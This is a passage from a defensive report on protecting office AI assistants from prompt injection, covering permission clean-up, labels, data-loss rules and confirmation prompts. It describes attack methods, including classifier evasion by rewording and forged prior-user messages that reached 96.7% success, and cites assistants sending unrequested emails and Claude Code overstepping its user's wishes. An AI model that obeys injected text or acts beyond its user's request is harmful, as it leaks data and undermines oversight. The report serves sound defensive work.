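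Microsoft gives administrators a report on the use of each, and another that counts the people with permission to at least some of a site's content. The administrator can then ask the site's owner to review who has access and remove people, groups or links. This doesn't work if the owner has left, which may well be true of the forgotten salary site from 2021. Microsoft's ownership policy can find sites with fewer than two owners and identify people who could take on the role.

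New links will undo the work unless the defaults change. Microsoft advises making links to specific people the default and hiding the built-in group from the list employees choose from. Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* suggests keeping company-wide links as a secondary option, so that employees don't have to add large groups instead. With Copilot, adding a large group can be worse than using a company-wide link, because the group's members can find the file without following a link.

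After this clean-up, the assistant can still read the employee's own mail and files, and everything shared with the employee's groups.

### Which sites the assistant searches

Site owners may take a long time to review years of permissions. Microsoft has three controls that administrators can apply sooner:

| Control | What it does | What Copilot can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access control | Limits a site to one specified group of users | The whole site, when a member of that group asks |
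| Restricted content discovery | Hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search but leaves its permissions alone | Documents the user has open, and all of OneDrive |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites | The user's mail, chats, calendar and OneDrive, and up to 2,000 files they used recently, received directly or keep on sites they often visit |

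Restricted access control is the strongest option because it removes the access itself. According to Microsoft, people outside the specified group lose access even if they previously had permission or a shared link. Another vendor's assistant acting for one of them should lose access too.

Restricted content discovery does not change who can open the salary file. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting can take over a week to reach Copilot on a site with more than 500,000 items, and users can still find files they recently worked with. Microsoft announced in July that it was removing this exception (Microsoft, 2026) and later moved the expected completion to late September (Microsoft, 2026). An assessor can check whether the exception still applies by opening a harmless file on a hidden site and then asking Copilot about it.

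Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* says the approved list takes effect within an hour. A hub, which is a site that groups related sites, counts as one entry however many sites belong to it, so an administrator who approves a hub without checking those sites may let in a badly protected one. In one place, Microsoft also lists "sites that users already have permissions to" among the sites that stay searchable. That contradicts its own example, in which an employee can no longer find a budget site that was left off the list, so this control also needs a test.

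Google's controls over what Gemini searches have gaps too. Google says the switch for Gemini's sources in Workspace doesn't apply to the separate Gemini app or the research tool NotebookLM. Another setting turns off Gemini's features inside a service, but Google says that if an administrator turns them off in Drive, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet.

### Labels and the right to extract text

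Some sensitive files have to stay open to the people who work with them. Microsoft lets an organisation attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email. A label can encrypt the content and set what each person may do with it. Copilot needs the user to have two rights: VIEW, to read the content, and EXTRACT, to copy text from it. Microsoft says that if the user has VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarise the content but can still give the user a link to it. Copilot Cowork also needs both rights to return encrypted data.

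When an administrator sets up an encrypting label, the preselected permission level, "Editor", includes EXTRACT. For email, "Encrypt-Only" also includes it, but "Do Not Forward" doesn't. A company could easily encrypt thousands of files and find that Copilot still summarises them.

Even a correctly configured label leaves gaps:

- The person who encrypted a file always has EXTRACT, so an injected assistant in the personnel manager's account could still read a salary file the manager had encrypted.
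- Files don't inherit the label of the site or team that holds them.
- Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams chats or on data from connectors.
- In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the organisation has set up data loss prevention there.
- Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, checks only the rights of the person asking, so its answer may show colleagues the contents of a file they can't open.

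Microsoft offers Double Key Encryption for the few files that are extremely sensitive, and Copilot can't read files encrypted this way. Denying the EXTRACT usage right affects people as well as Copilot, because a finance analyst without it can't copy a figure into a forecast.

Google similarly ties Gemini's access to copying. According to Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files*, Gemini can't use a file on behalf of someone whom a rule bars from downloading, printing or copying it. An administrator can apply the rule to everyone, including the owner, or only to viewers and commenters, in which case Gemini can still use the file on behalf of editors.

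All of this depends on file labels. In August 2026 Google (2026) opened a beta in which Gemini labels files in Drive. Administrators previously had to label a set of training files by hand. If Gemini misses a salary file, a rule that relies on the label won't protect it.

### Rules that block labelled items

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules can keep labelled items out of Copilot's answers without encrypting them, so employees can still copy the text themselves. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without these rules, Copilot and agents process every document the user can open, whatever its classification.

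A blocked file can still appear among the sources of an answer, according to Microsoft. The assistant can't read the text, but a file name such as "Offer to shareholders, final price 42" would reveal the price. Labels that encrypt files have the same weakness because a search can find a protected file through its metadata, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) pointed out. Sensitive files therefore need names that don't reveal their contents.

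The rules cover labelled email only if it was sent on or after 1 January 2025. For files, they used to cover only those in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) extends them to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including the user's own computer. A change to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot.

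Microsoft has another type of rule that checks what the user types for sensitive data, such as credit card numbers. An assessor shouldn't count it as protection against injection, because it won't detect card numbers that a hijacked assistant finds in the user's mailbox.

Google's rules can check the material that Gemini finds. According to Google, an administrator can block sources that contain specific data, such as a US Social Security number. This also protects files that nobody has labelled. The rules cover Drive and, in beta, Gmail and Chat, but not Gemini Enterprise or Gemini in Chrome. An "audit only" setting records a violation without stopping Gemini, so the assessor should check which action each rule takes.

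### A rule that failed

In early 2026, a fault in Copilot Chat let it use emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had a confidential label and a rule based on that label should have excluded them. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue".

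*Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) and *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) both report that Microsoft confirmed the problem and that Copilot summarised the protected messages. A fix was rolling out by 10 February, 20 days after the first reports. The fault may have begun before those January reports, which show only when customers noticed it.

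No attacker caused the fault, and Copilot was summarising messages in users' own mailboxes, which they could already open. But an attacker who injected instructions during those weeks could have reached confidential messages that the company believed it had blocked. Sent mail is likely to include messages that a company would label confidential.

After the fix for this fault arrived, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. An administrator could repeat this test each month with a similar message in every mail folder, since a test that used only the inbox would have missed the fault.

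### Splitting and narrowing what an agent can do

A company can give one assistant permission to search mail and a different assistant permission to send it. The assistant that reads mail could still leak data through an image or a link, so the company has to close those routes as well.

The separation also fails if the first assistant passes its output straight to the second, because the summary can include an attacker's instructions. In the Enron mailbox experiment by Chang, Bao and colleagues, dividing the work among several agents made one attack far more successful. It's safer for an employee to read the summary and decide what to pass on, or for software to track where the text came from and restrict how it's used.

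Agents that run without a user present need even narrower access. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes how Google limits the automated flows that employees build in Studio. Each flow gets its own identity with a small subset of its owner's permissions, enough for its tasks. A flow that sends email through Gmail can't open Drive or Chat. Quinney, a product manager at Google, says that if an attacker takes over such a flow, the damage is limited to the user's Gmail data and actions.

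For a finance director, that could still be very serious, because a flow that can read and send mail has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta within Gmail alone. A flow that only sends a weekly reminder doesn't need to read the mailbox. An assessor should check which Gmail permissions a flow actually has, because they can infer little about this risk from its lack of access to Drive.

A separate identity also makes an attack easier to trace and stop. Google's audit logs record when a flow took an action and under whose authority. An administrator can pause all flows, or remove one flow's Drive access, without locking the employee out. But the identity can become a risk if its permissions grow every time someone adds a task, as employees' permissions do.

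According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, these agents can request access to Workspace data unless an administrator changes the setting. Administrators can also block agents in general and allow only selected ones. In Studio, according to Google, AI steps can search both Workspace and the public web by default, and an administrator can turn off either. A flow that summarises internal reports has little need for web search, which could expose it to pages written by anyone.

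Access can also end after a set time. Microsoft's policy for inactive SharePoint sites has the owner confirm whether anyone still needs the site. If not, the administrator can make it read-only and have it archived after three, six, nine or 12 months, after which Copilot no longer uses it. If this policy had been in place and the owner had answered, Copilot would have lost access to the 2021 salary site long before the employee joined operations in 2025. Deleting old mail on a schedule has a similar effect on mailboxes, but time limits don't affect recent messages.

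### Estimating what remains: an invented example

Suppose an employee's assistant can reach 40,000 messages, 3,000 of the employee's own files, 25,000 files shared with their groups and 180,000 files under company-wide links. That makes 248,000 items. The company removes the links, then limits the assistant to the 2,000 most recent messages and 8,000 chosen files.

| Stage | Items within reach | Reduction from the start | Examples of damaging items still within reach |
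|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 248,000 | None | Board minutes, the salary file, a password-reset message |
| After removing the links | 68,000 | 73% | The salary file, a password-reset message |
| After limiting messages and files | 10,000 | 96% | A password-reset message |

The first reduction is smaller than it looks if the employee has followed few of the links. If they have followed links to only 2,000 of the 180,000 files, Copilot's search can find 70,000 items today, and removing the links cuts that by about 3%. Both numbers are worth recording, because the employee may later follow a link to the board minutes, and Copilot's search could then find them.

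Limiting which messages the assistant can read would take more than Microsoft's site controls, because the list of approved sites leaves the whole mailbox available. A company that builds its own assistant could have the search software return only recent mail. Telling the model to ignore older messages wouldn't be enough, because an injection can override that instruction.

An attacker who gets a password-reset message with a working link may be able to take over the employee's account with another service, such as the payroll provider. Limiting the assistant to recent mail doesn't help, because a reset message is most useful when it is new. The attacker may also be able to trigger one, since many services email a reset link when anyone enters the employee's address on the login page.

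If leaking an ordinary item costs the company $1 on average and leaking the reset message costs $500,000, the total possible loss falls by only 32%, from about $748,000 to $510,000, although the number of items has fallen by 96%. These costs are invented too, but in any realistic case some items would be more harmful to leak than others.

An assessor should therefore rank what remains by its worst item as well as by volume. For each employee, the assessor can start with a short list of things that would do serious damage on their own, such as login details, unpublished results or a signed contract. Each may need its own control. For example, excluding external mail would keep out most password reset messages, because outside services send them, and a second login step on the payroll account would make a stolen reset link much less useful.

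### Lowering the attack's success rate

A company could instead try to make injections fail more often, for example with better filters. Suppose attackers make 200 independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰, the same formula as for the widely shared salary file. With a success rate of 1%, this is 87%. Halving the rate to 0.5% lowers it only to 63%. To get it down to 10%, the company would have to cut the attackers' success rate to about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

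Halving the rate halves the average number of successful attacks, from two to one. That is a real gain if every success does about the same harm, but a smaller one if the first success already gives the attacker the merger price, because stealing the same number again adds little. Cutting access reduces what any successful attack can take, no matter how many attempts came before it.

The assumption of independence is weak. Suppose attackers send the same email to 200 employees who all use the same assistant, and the wording has a 1% chance of working on that assistant. In the extreme case, it works on all 200 or on none. The chance of at least one success is then 1%, rather than the 87% that independence implies. The average is still two successes, so successful attacks would be less frequent but the company would lose far more in each one.

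Attackers can also learn from failures, as the ReLeak team's AI agents did, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. A vendor that notices an early attack, however, may block the rest. The formula shows why a low success rate isn't reassuring by itself, but an assessor shouldn't present 87% as a forecast.

### What the cuts cost

An assistant with less access answers fewer questions. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites leads to inaccurate or incomplete results, and that Copilot's buttons disappear from the hidden sites. The approved list of sites also changes ordinary search for colleagues who don't use Copilot.

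How much a permission cut inconveniences people depends on whether they were using the access. In the invented example, the employee would hardly notice losing 178,000 files they had never opened. But limiting the assistant to 2,000 messages can make its answers worse. If the employee asks what the company agreed with the bank last spring, the assistant may find nothing, or it may give an incomplete answer based on a recent message.

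Employees who get poor answers may turn to tools the company hasn't approved. Microsoft says that more and more people use "lesser known and untrusted shadow AI applications" at work, but it gives no figures and sells software to control such applications. The risk is still plausible, because an employee who can copy text from a contract can paste it into any chatbot. Encryption helps to some extent. In a discussion hosted by Microsoft (2026), one of its employees explained that if someone uploads a file with an encrypting label to another AI tool, the tool can't read it. But the person who wrote the contract could upload a copy without the label.

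The least disruptive cuts should therefore come first, starting with access nobody uses. Microsoft treats hiding overshared sites and applying blocking rules as temporary protection, and tells administrators to remove both measures once the permissions are right. Giving employees an easy way to report questions the assistant can no longer answer also helps. If many of those questions concern the same site, its owner can correct the permissions and the administrator can make the site searchable again.

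## Choosing which actions need the user's confirmation

Even after a company has removed every unnecessary permission, its assistant can usually still send messages and share files, because people want it to. The company has four choices for each remaining action. It can allow the assistant to act without asking. It can allow the action with undo, so that the assistant tells the user and gives them time to cancel or reverse it. It can require a confirmation prompt, and software holds the action until the user approves it. Or it can forbid the action and leave users to do it themselves.

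### Four questions about each action

The choice depends on whether the action affects anything outside the company, whether someone can undo it, how sensitive the data is, and whether the assistant has already read untrusted content. Vendors use similar tests. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo.

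OpenAI's three tests cover only the action, not whether a stranger's email caused it, so untrusted content needs a separate test. Nassi and colleagues recommend that users confirm operations involving data from outside sources. For memory, they go further and would stop Gemini from saving anything about the user once it has used a tool that brings in outside data.

If that test applied to every action, the user would have to confirm almost all of them, because an office assistant reads strangers' email all day. It is better to use the test to tighten the setting only for actions that affect other people, and not for drafts. The test also has to cover the whole conversation, because a rule that checked only the current turn could have missed the attacks on Gemini that took effect when the user next replied, with a remark such as "thanks".

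### Five cases

These settings would suit an ordinary company:

| Action | Normal setting | Reason | When to be stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Allow | Nobody else sees it until the user sends it | Not needed if the user reads drafts before sending |
| Send to a colleague | Allow with undo | The message stays inside the company, but a false one can spread | Confirm if the assistant has read untrusted content and the user didn't name the recipient |
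| Send to a new outside address | Confirm | Nobody can reliably recall the message | Forbid if it contains confidential data |
| Share a folder | Confirm | The owner can withdraw access, but not copies | Forbid for outsiders if the folder holds confidential files |
| Create a forwarding rule | Forbid | The rule keeps sending messages after the conversation ends | Already the strictest setting |

A short delay before sending could let the user undo messages to colleagues. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button, followed by a notice of what the assistant did and a way to reverse it. They left the countdown out of their risk estimates because it relies on the user to notice the attack, and they recommend it only as a last resort. It doesn't help with a task that runs at night. But if the employee asked Copilot to send the summary to Anna, the stranger can change only the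 text, and Anna may well question a merger price that looks wrong.

The assistant doesn't need to ask for confirmation every time it emails an outside address the employee has written to before, such as the bank's. It does need to ask when the message contains sensitive data, because an attacker may have taken over the recipient's mailbox.

Sharing a folder is riskier than it looks, because one approval gives access to every file in it and often to files added later. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* lists sharing a document among the actions that typically pause for approval. For a folder, the prompt should at least show the number of files and name any labeled confidential. It could also offer to share a single file instead, since that is often all the user wants to share.

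A user who approves a forwarding rule is approving the disclosure of messages that nobody has written yet. Copilot Cowork permits mail rules and shows a detailed card explaining what the rule will do. That is a reasonable design, but few employees need an assistant to create a forwarding rule, because they can create one in the mail settings. Microsoft forbids some other actions outright. For example, Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*.

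### What the prompt should contain

Suppose a hijacked assistant tries to email the merger price to a stranger, and the employee sees only the prompt "Allow Copilot to send an email?" The employee can't judge the request from that. The prompt needs to show the full address, since a display name can be anything, and note that the employee has never written to that address. It also needs to show the exact text of the email and the name of every attached file.

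The confirmation prompt should also show where the request came from. In this case, the employee asked only for a summary, and the address appears only in an email from an unknown sender. Showing this would reveal the attack more clearly than anything else on the screen. This is also the hardest information to provide, because the model keeps no record of which text led to a tool call. Software can make a cruder check by searching for the address in what the user typed and in the messages the assistant retrieved.

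The software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely. It should then run exactly the call the user approved. If the model changes the recipient or adds a file, the user must approve the call again.

Current products provide part of this. According to Microsoft, Cowork shows a preview of the content for some actions and a summary for others. It labels medium-risk and high-risk actions with their risk level and puts the technical details behind a "Show parameters" button. ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details" to review the exact email, a step that people in a hurry may skip. Neither Microsoft's description of the dialog nor OpenAI's description of the card mentions where the request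 came from.

Each approval should also cover only one action. Cowork's "Don't ask again" option skips the prompt for "similar actions" in the same conversation, and "Approve All" accepts every pending request at once. If the employee chooses "Don't ask again" when sending a harmless message, a stranger's email that Cowork reads later in the conversation may be able to trigger another message without a prompt. The side panel lists these standing approvals, so a careful user can check them.

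Nothing in the conversation or in retrieved text should count as approval, including a "thanks" from the user or an email claiming that the user has already agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this mistake in a second model that checks the actions of the company's coding tool, Claude Code. In most of the cases the company examined where the checking model wrongly allowed an action, it recognised the danger but accepted something in the session as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

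### Fixed rules and the model's judgement

In some products, a fixed software rule determines when the user must confirm an action. For instance, before running a tool call, the software checks whether the recipient's address belongs to the company. If it doesn't, the user is asked to confirm, regardless of any instructions the model read in an email. In other products, the vendor instructs the model to ask before doing anything risky, and the model judges which actions qualify. This is more flexible, since a model can work out that "clear my afternoon" will affect 12 people, but a hijacked assistant may follow the attacker's instruction not to ask.

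Nassi and colleagues suggest that when one request triggers several tools of the same agent, the user should confirm each tool after the first. This rule is fixed and requires no judgement about content. In their calendar attack, Gemini had to read the week's events before it could delete one, so the deletion would have triggered a prompt. The rule could also be tiresome, because a user who asks Gemini to delete three Saturday events might have to approve each deletion. In Google's example, Gemini lists all three and asks once. Google describes its system as "contextual" and says that deleting an event "may" trigger a prompt, but doesn't specify whether a rule or a model decides. An assessor can get some idea by telling Gemini to delete a test event without asking for confirmation. If no prompt appears, the model probably influences the decision.

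Microsoft uses a mostly fixed rule for plugins, which connect agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot to other services. According to Microsoft, Copilot asks for permission the first time it uses a plugin. After that, it retrieves data without asking, but before any other request it prompts the user and shows the data it will send. However, a retrieval request can also carry data to the other service in its search terms, much as an image address can. Developers can also mark a tool as read-only, which turns off its later prompts, and can write the confirmation text themselves. A company that installs a plugin therefore relies on the plugin's developer to label the tools correctly.

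In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a stricter control for Copilot Studio as in development. It would let an agent's builder require human approval for a particular tool, regardless of the agent's instructions. Users could still approve the tool for a whole session.

Anthropic's second model is a compromise between a rule and the assistant's own judgement. It sees the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the documents the assistant has read. Text hidden in an email therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked assistant can't persuade it to approve an action. The model can still misjudge an action, as the mistakes over consent show.

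### What the products ask about

In Google Workspace Studio, whether a step needs approval depends mainly on whether it shares data outside the organisation. According to Google's *Require approval for flows*, an administrator can require users to approve any such step, for example adding content to a file or messaging an external group, before an automated flow continues. The administrator can choose "Always", "Never" or "Let user decide". "Let user decide" currently works like "Always", but Google plans to let users turn on automatic approval, so a company that wants to keep the prompts should choose "Always" now.

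Third-party connectors and custom steps have separate approval settings, which default to "Never" because both features are off by default. An administrator who turns on connectors should check their approval setting at the same time. Studio's data loss rules can also make the decision depend on how sensitive the data is. Quinney explains that these rules either block a step or require confirmation, based on the data the flow has used and who can see the result.

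Copilot Cowork asks for confirmation of a wider range of actions. Microsoft's list covers payments, personal information submitted to websites, messages to other people, account changes, and sensitive matters such as health forms. It doesn't distinguish messages to colleagues from messages to strangers, so someone who sends a lot of internal mail through Cowork could see many prompts for each one that matters.

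ChatGPT's users can have it ask for confirmation before every action, before any change, or only before higher-risk actions. ChatGPT may also refuse a request without asking for confirmation. Members of company-managed workspaces can't approve an action permanently. Their administrators can forbid actions altogether. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, administrators choose which Outlook actions ChatGPT can take, and can decide in advance that when OpenAI adds new actions, only read actions will be enabled.

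Claude's connector for Microsoft 365 lets administrators set each tool that makes changes to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, users at companies that added the connector before 9 November 2026 must, by default, confirm every use of 11 tools until at least 9 December. These include tools for sending email, changing calendar events and setting automatic replies. The connector's permissions also cover inbox rules, but none of the 11 tools creates them, so an administrator should check separately whether Claude can create a forwarding rule and, if it can, block it from doing so.

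Scheduled tasks need a different arrangement because nobody may be there to answer a prompt. Microsoft says that Copilot may ask for the necessary approvals when the user sets up a task. The user then approves messages before Copilot has read the emails that will influence their content. In Claude, some scheduled tasks can use any tool set to "Always allow" without asking, but may lose access to tools that need approval. When they do, the company loses some convenience, but instructions in a stranger's email can't make Claude use those tools while nobody is there.

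### How carefully people read prompts

The most detailed figures on approval habits come from Claude Code, so they concern programmers, not office staff. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%). This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

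Many users also turn confirmation prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

A controlled study gives better evidence of whether people notice danger. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

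Office workers could do better than the testers, who had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, whereas employees care about their own mailboxes. They could also do worse, because an email to a fraudster may look like ordinary business, while a dangerous command can be obvious to a programmer. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading after enough prompts. It may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

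The number of prompts still matters. An employee who gets 30 a day will see 7,500 over a year of 250 working days, and could easily miss a single malicious request among them. If the assistant asks only about new outside recipients, and there are two a day, the total is 500. At ten seconds each, 7,500 prompts take about 21 hours a year. In the same time, the employee could take two and a half minutes over each of the 500. Prompts for shared folders, at one a week, would add only about 50 a year.

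However, showing fewer prompts won't be enough. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much chance to tire of prompts. The prompt also has to make the danger visible, so it should show the unfamiliar address and where the request came from.

Microsoft tells Cowork's users that they are "responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf". Nassi and colleagues argue that vendors can't rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses, because most users aren't security experts. The tester study supports their argument, since even professionals did badly.

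Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that the automatic check would replace most prompts by default in new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In the tester study, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check let through. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the difference between the check and the testers is too large to dismiss for that reason.

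The check did worse on a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. Anthropic says that switching to the check is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

Evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. Only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded without it, so the check had few attacks to stop. A similar automatic review in OpenAI's coding tool cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the tests, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its review. An office could use an automatic check like these for routine actions and ask the employee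 to confirm only the few that need it.

### Leaks without a prompt

A confirmation prompt can stop only the actions that trigger it, and searching for data or displaying it usually doesn't. After the first use, Copilot's plugins retrieve data without asking, and ChatGPT has a setting that permits all reading. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude's Gmail connector reads mail without asking by default and asks before making changes.

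EchoLeak and the image chain in ReLeak needed only a search and an answer on the screen, so neither gave the employee anything to approve. Asking for confirmation before every search would bring the daily total of confirmations back up to 30 or more. It also wouldn't help much, because an employee who has just asked about the merger will naturally agree to a search for "merger". Those leaks have to be stopped at the exfiltration route. Approval screens can also mislead the user, because an attacker may be able to influence what they show.

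Confirmation prompts that are rare and specific can still stop an attack that needs a visible action. A hijacked assistant has to make a tool call to send an email, share a folder or create a mail rule, and a fixed rule can hold that call until the user confirms it, whatever the attacker's email said. An employee who asked for a summary and is then asked to approve sending the merger price to an unknown address has good reason to refuse. If the employee doesn't answer, the email isn't sent.

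## Separating untrusted text from sensitive data and tools

Vendors also try to stop untrusted text before it can lead to an action or a leak. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model follows the injected instructions. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but says that detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem.

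### Filters that look for injected instructions

An injection classifier is a model that estimates how likely a text is to contain injected instructions. Developers train it on known attacks and harmless text. Software runs the classifier on each email or file before the assistant's main model reads it, and removes or blocks anything flagged.

Google began rolling out classifiers of this kind for Gemini in 2025. It says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure injections. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* how Google updates its classifiers. Staff collect new attacks from their own tests, outside researchers and public reports. Software generates variants of each attack, and Google retrains the classifiers on some variants and tests them on others. If an attack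 is urgent, Google can first block it with a simple text pattern, which is quicker than retraining.

Microsoft's classifier is called Prompt Shields, and developers can use it in their own applications. After EchoLeak got past its injection classifier, Microsoft added a check before email reaches the mailbox. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender for Office 365 has scanned email for injections by default since July 2026 for customers with Plan 2 or a Microsoft 365 E5 licence. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) adds that Defender quarantines these messages as high-confidence phishing. The feature was still in public preview in August. A quarantined message never enters the mailbox, so another vendor's connected assistant can't find it either. The check doesn't cover shared documents or web pages.

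Attackers can get around classifiers by rewording an instruction, encoding it, translating it into a less common language or putting it in an image. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a third-party summary of a talk by Google's Nicolas Lidzborski, lists these methods and warns that a language model used as a judge can itself be vulnerable to injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier PIGuard with an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the researchers' software could revise the wording after seeing what worked.

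Filters also remove text that users need. With either the PIGuard or ProtectAI classifier, the assistants completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking them.

### Marking untrusted text and training the model

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method of showing the model which text came from outside. The standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text, and the software marks it in one of three ways:

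- **Delimiting** puts a random marker before and after the text. An attacker who can't guess the marker can't fake the end of the passage.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between words.
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which the model can read but which looks nothing like the user's request.

Microsoft says the three differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the model's work. Google uses a related technique, "security thought reinforcement", which surrounds the retrieved text with reminders to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. Both companies' techniques still depend on the model following the guidance it is given.

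Vendors also train models to ignore embedded instructions. Gavish reports that this has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making routine work less efficient, but gives no figures. Results for other companies' models suggest that newer models resist familiar attacks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the standard attack succeeded on an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 0.3% of the time. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded between 43% and 88% of the time, depending on how much the user's request left open.

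Training a model to resist injection can make it less likely to warn users about an attack. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained this way. They gave both models emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

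### Why some injections may always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that looking for instructions hidden in data misses a harder problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The wording is normal, and the assistant should act on it only if the approval is real. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, including who asked for it, whom it affects and who authorised it.
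2. An attacker can make a false claim about that context which, if true, would make the action appropriate.
3. The assistant can't verify every such claim, so a genuine request and an attack can look exactly the same to it.
4. It must then treat both the same way. If it acts with probability p, it carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p.

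For a single pair of cases that the assistant can't tell apart, the two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The proof doesn't establish how common such pairs are, so it doesn't mean that half of all attacks succeed.

The company can give the assistant a way to check claims, which is the best reply to the theorem and one the researchers accept. If the software looks up the refund in the company's approval system, real and false claims no longer look the same, and the theorem no longer applies to them. The user can also confirm whether they approved something. The researchers answer that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. They expect the problem to grow as assistants work more independently. This is a good reason for an office to limit which unverified claims can trigger a payment or an outside message, but it doesn't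 show that every useful assistant must remain open to attack.

### Emails that claim prior approval

The researchers tested the problem with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone (such as the user or a manager) or a company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, the clause was neutral, for example saying that an automated reply would be fine. In one condition, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing.

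Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier did about as well as guessing at telling the emails apart. They received only the email and no record of what the user had authorised, which makes this result less surprising.

When the user hadn't asked for a reply, Llama sent one to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed approval and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign did so for 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claim made only a small difference, and both models' main mistake was to go beyond the user's request.

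Forged evidence worked much better on a stronger model. The researchers took 150 of the scenarios and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrite the emails to fool an assistant running on the same model. This raised the success rate from 0.67% to 96.7%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user in the quoted part of the email, and the assistant accepted it as the user's instruction. Without further changes, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

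The attacking model had access to the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant to send emails without asking the user first. This ruled out the simplest check, which is to have the user confirm each email. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, so the figures don't measure how often an attacker could steal a document. The researchers also didn't test designs that separate planning from untrusted text. The user had only asked the assistant to read or summarise mail, so software that allowed sending only at the user's request would have blocked all these emails without judging whether the approval was real.

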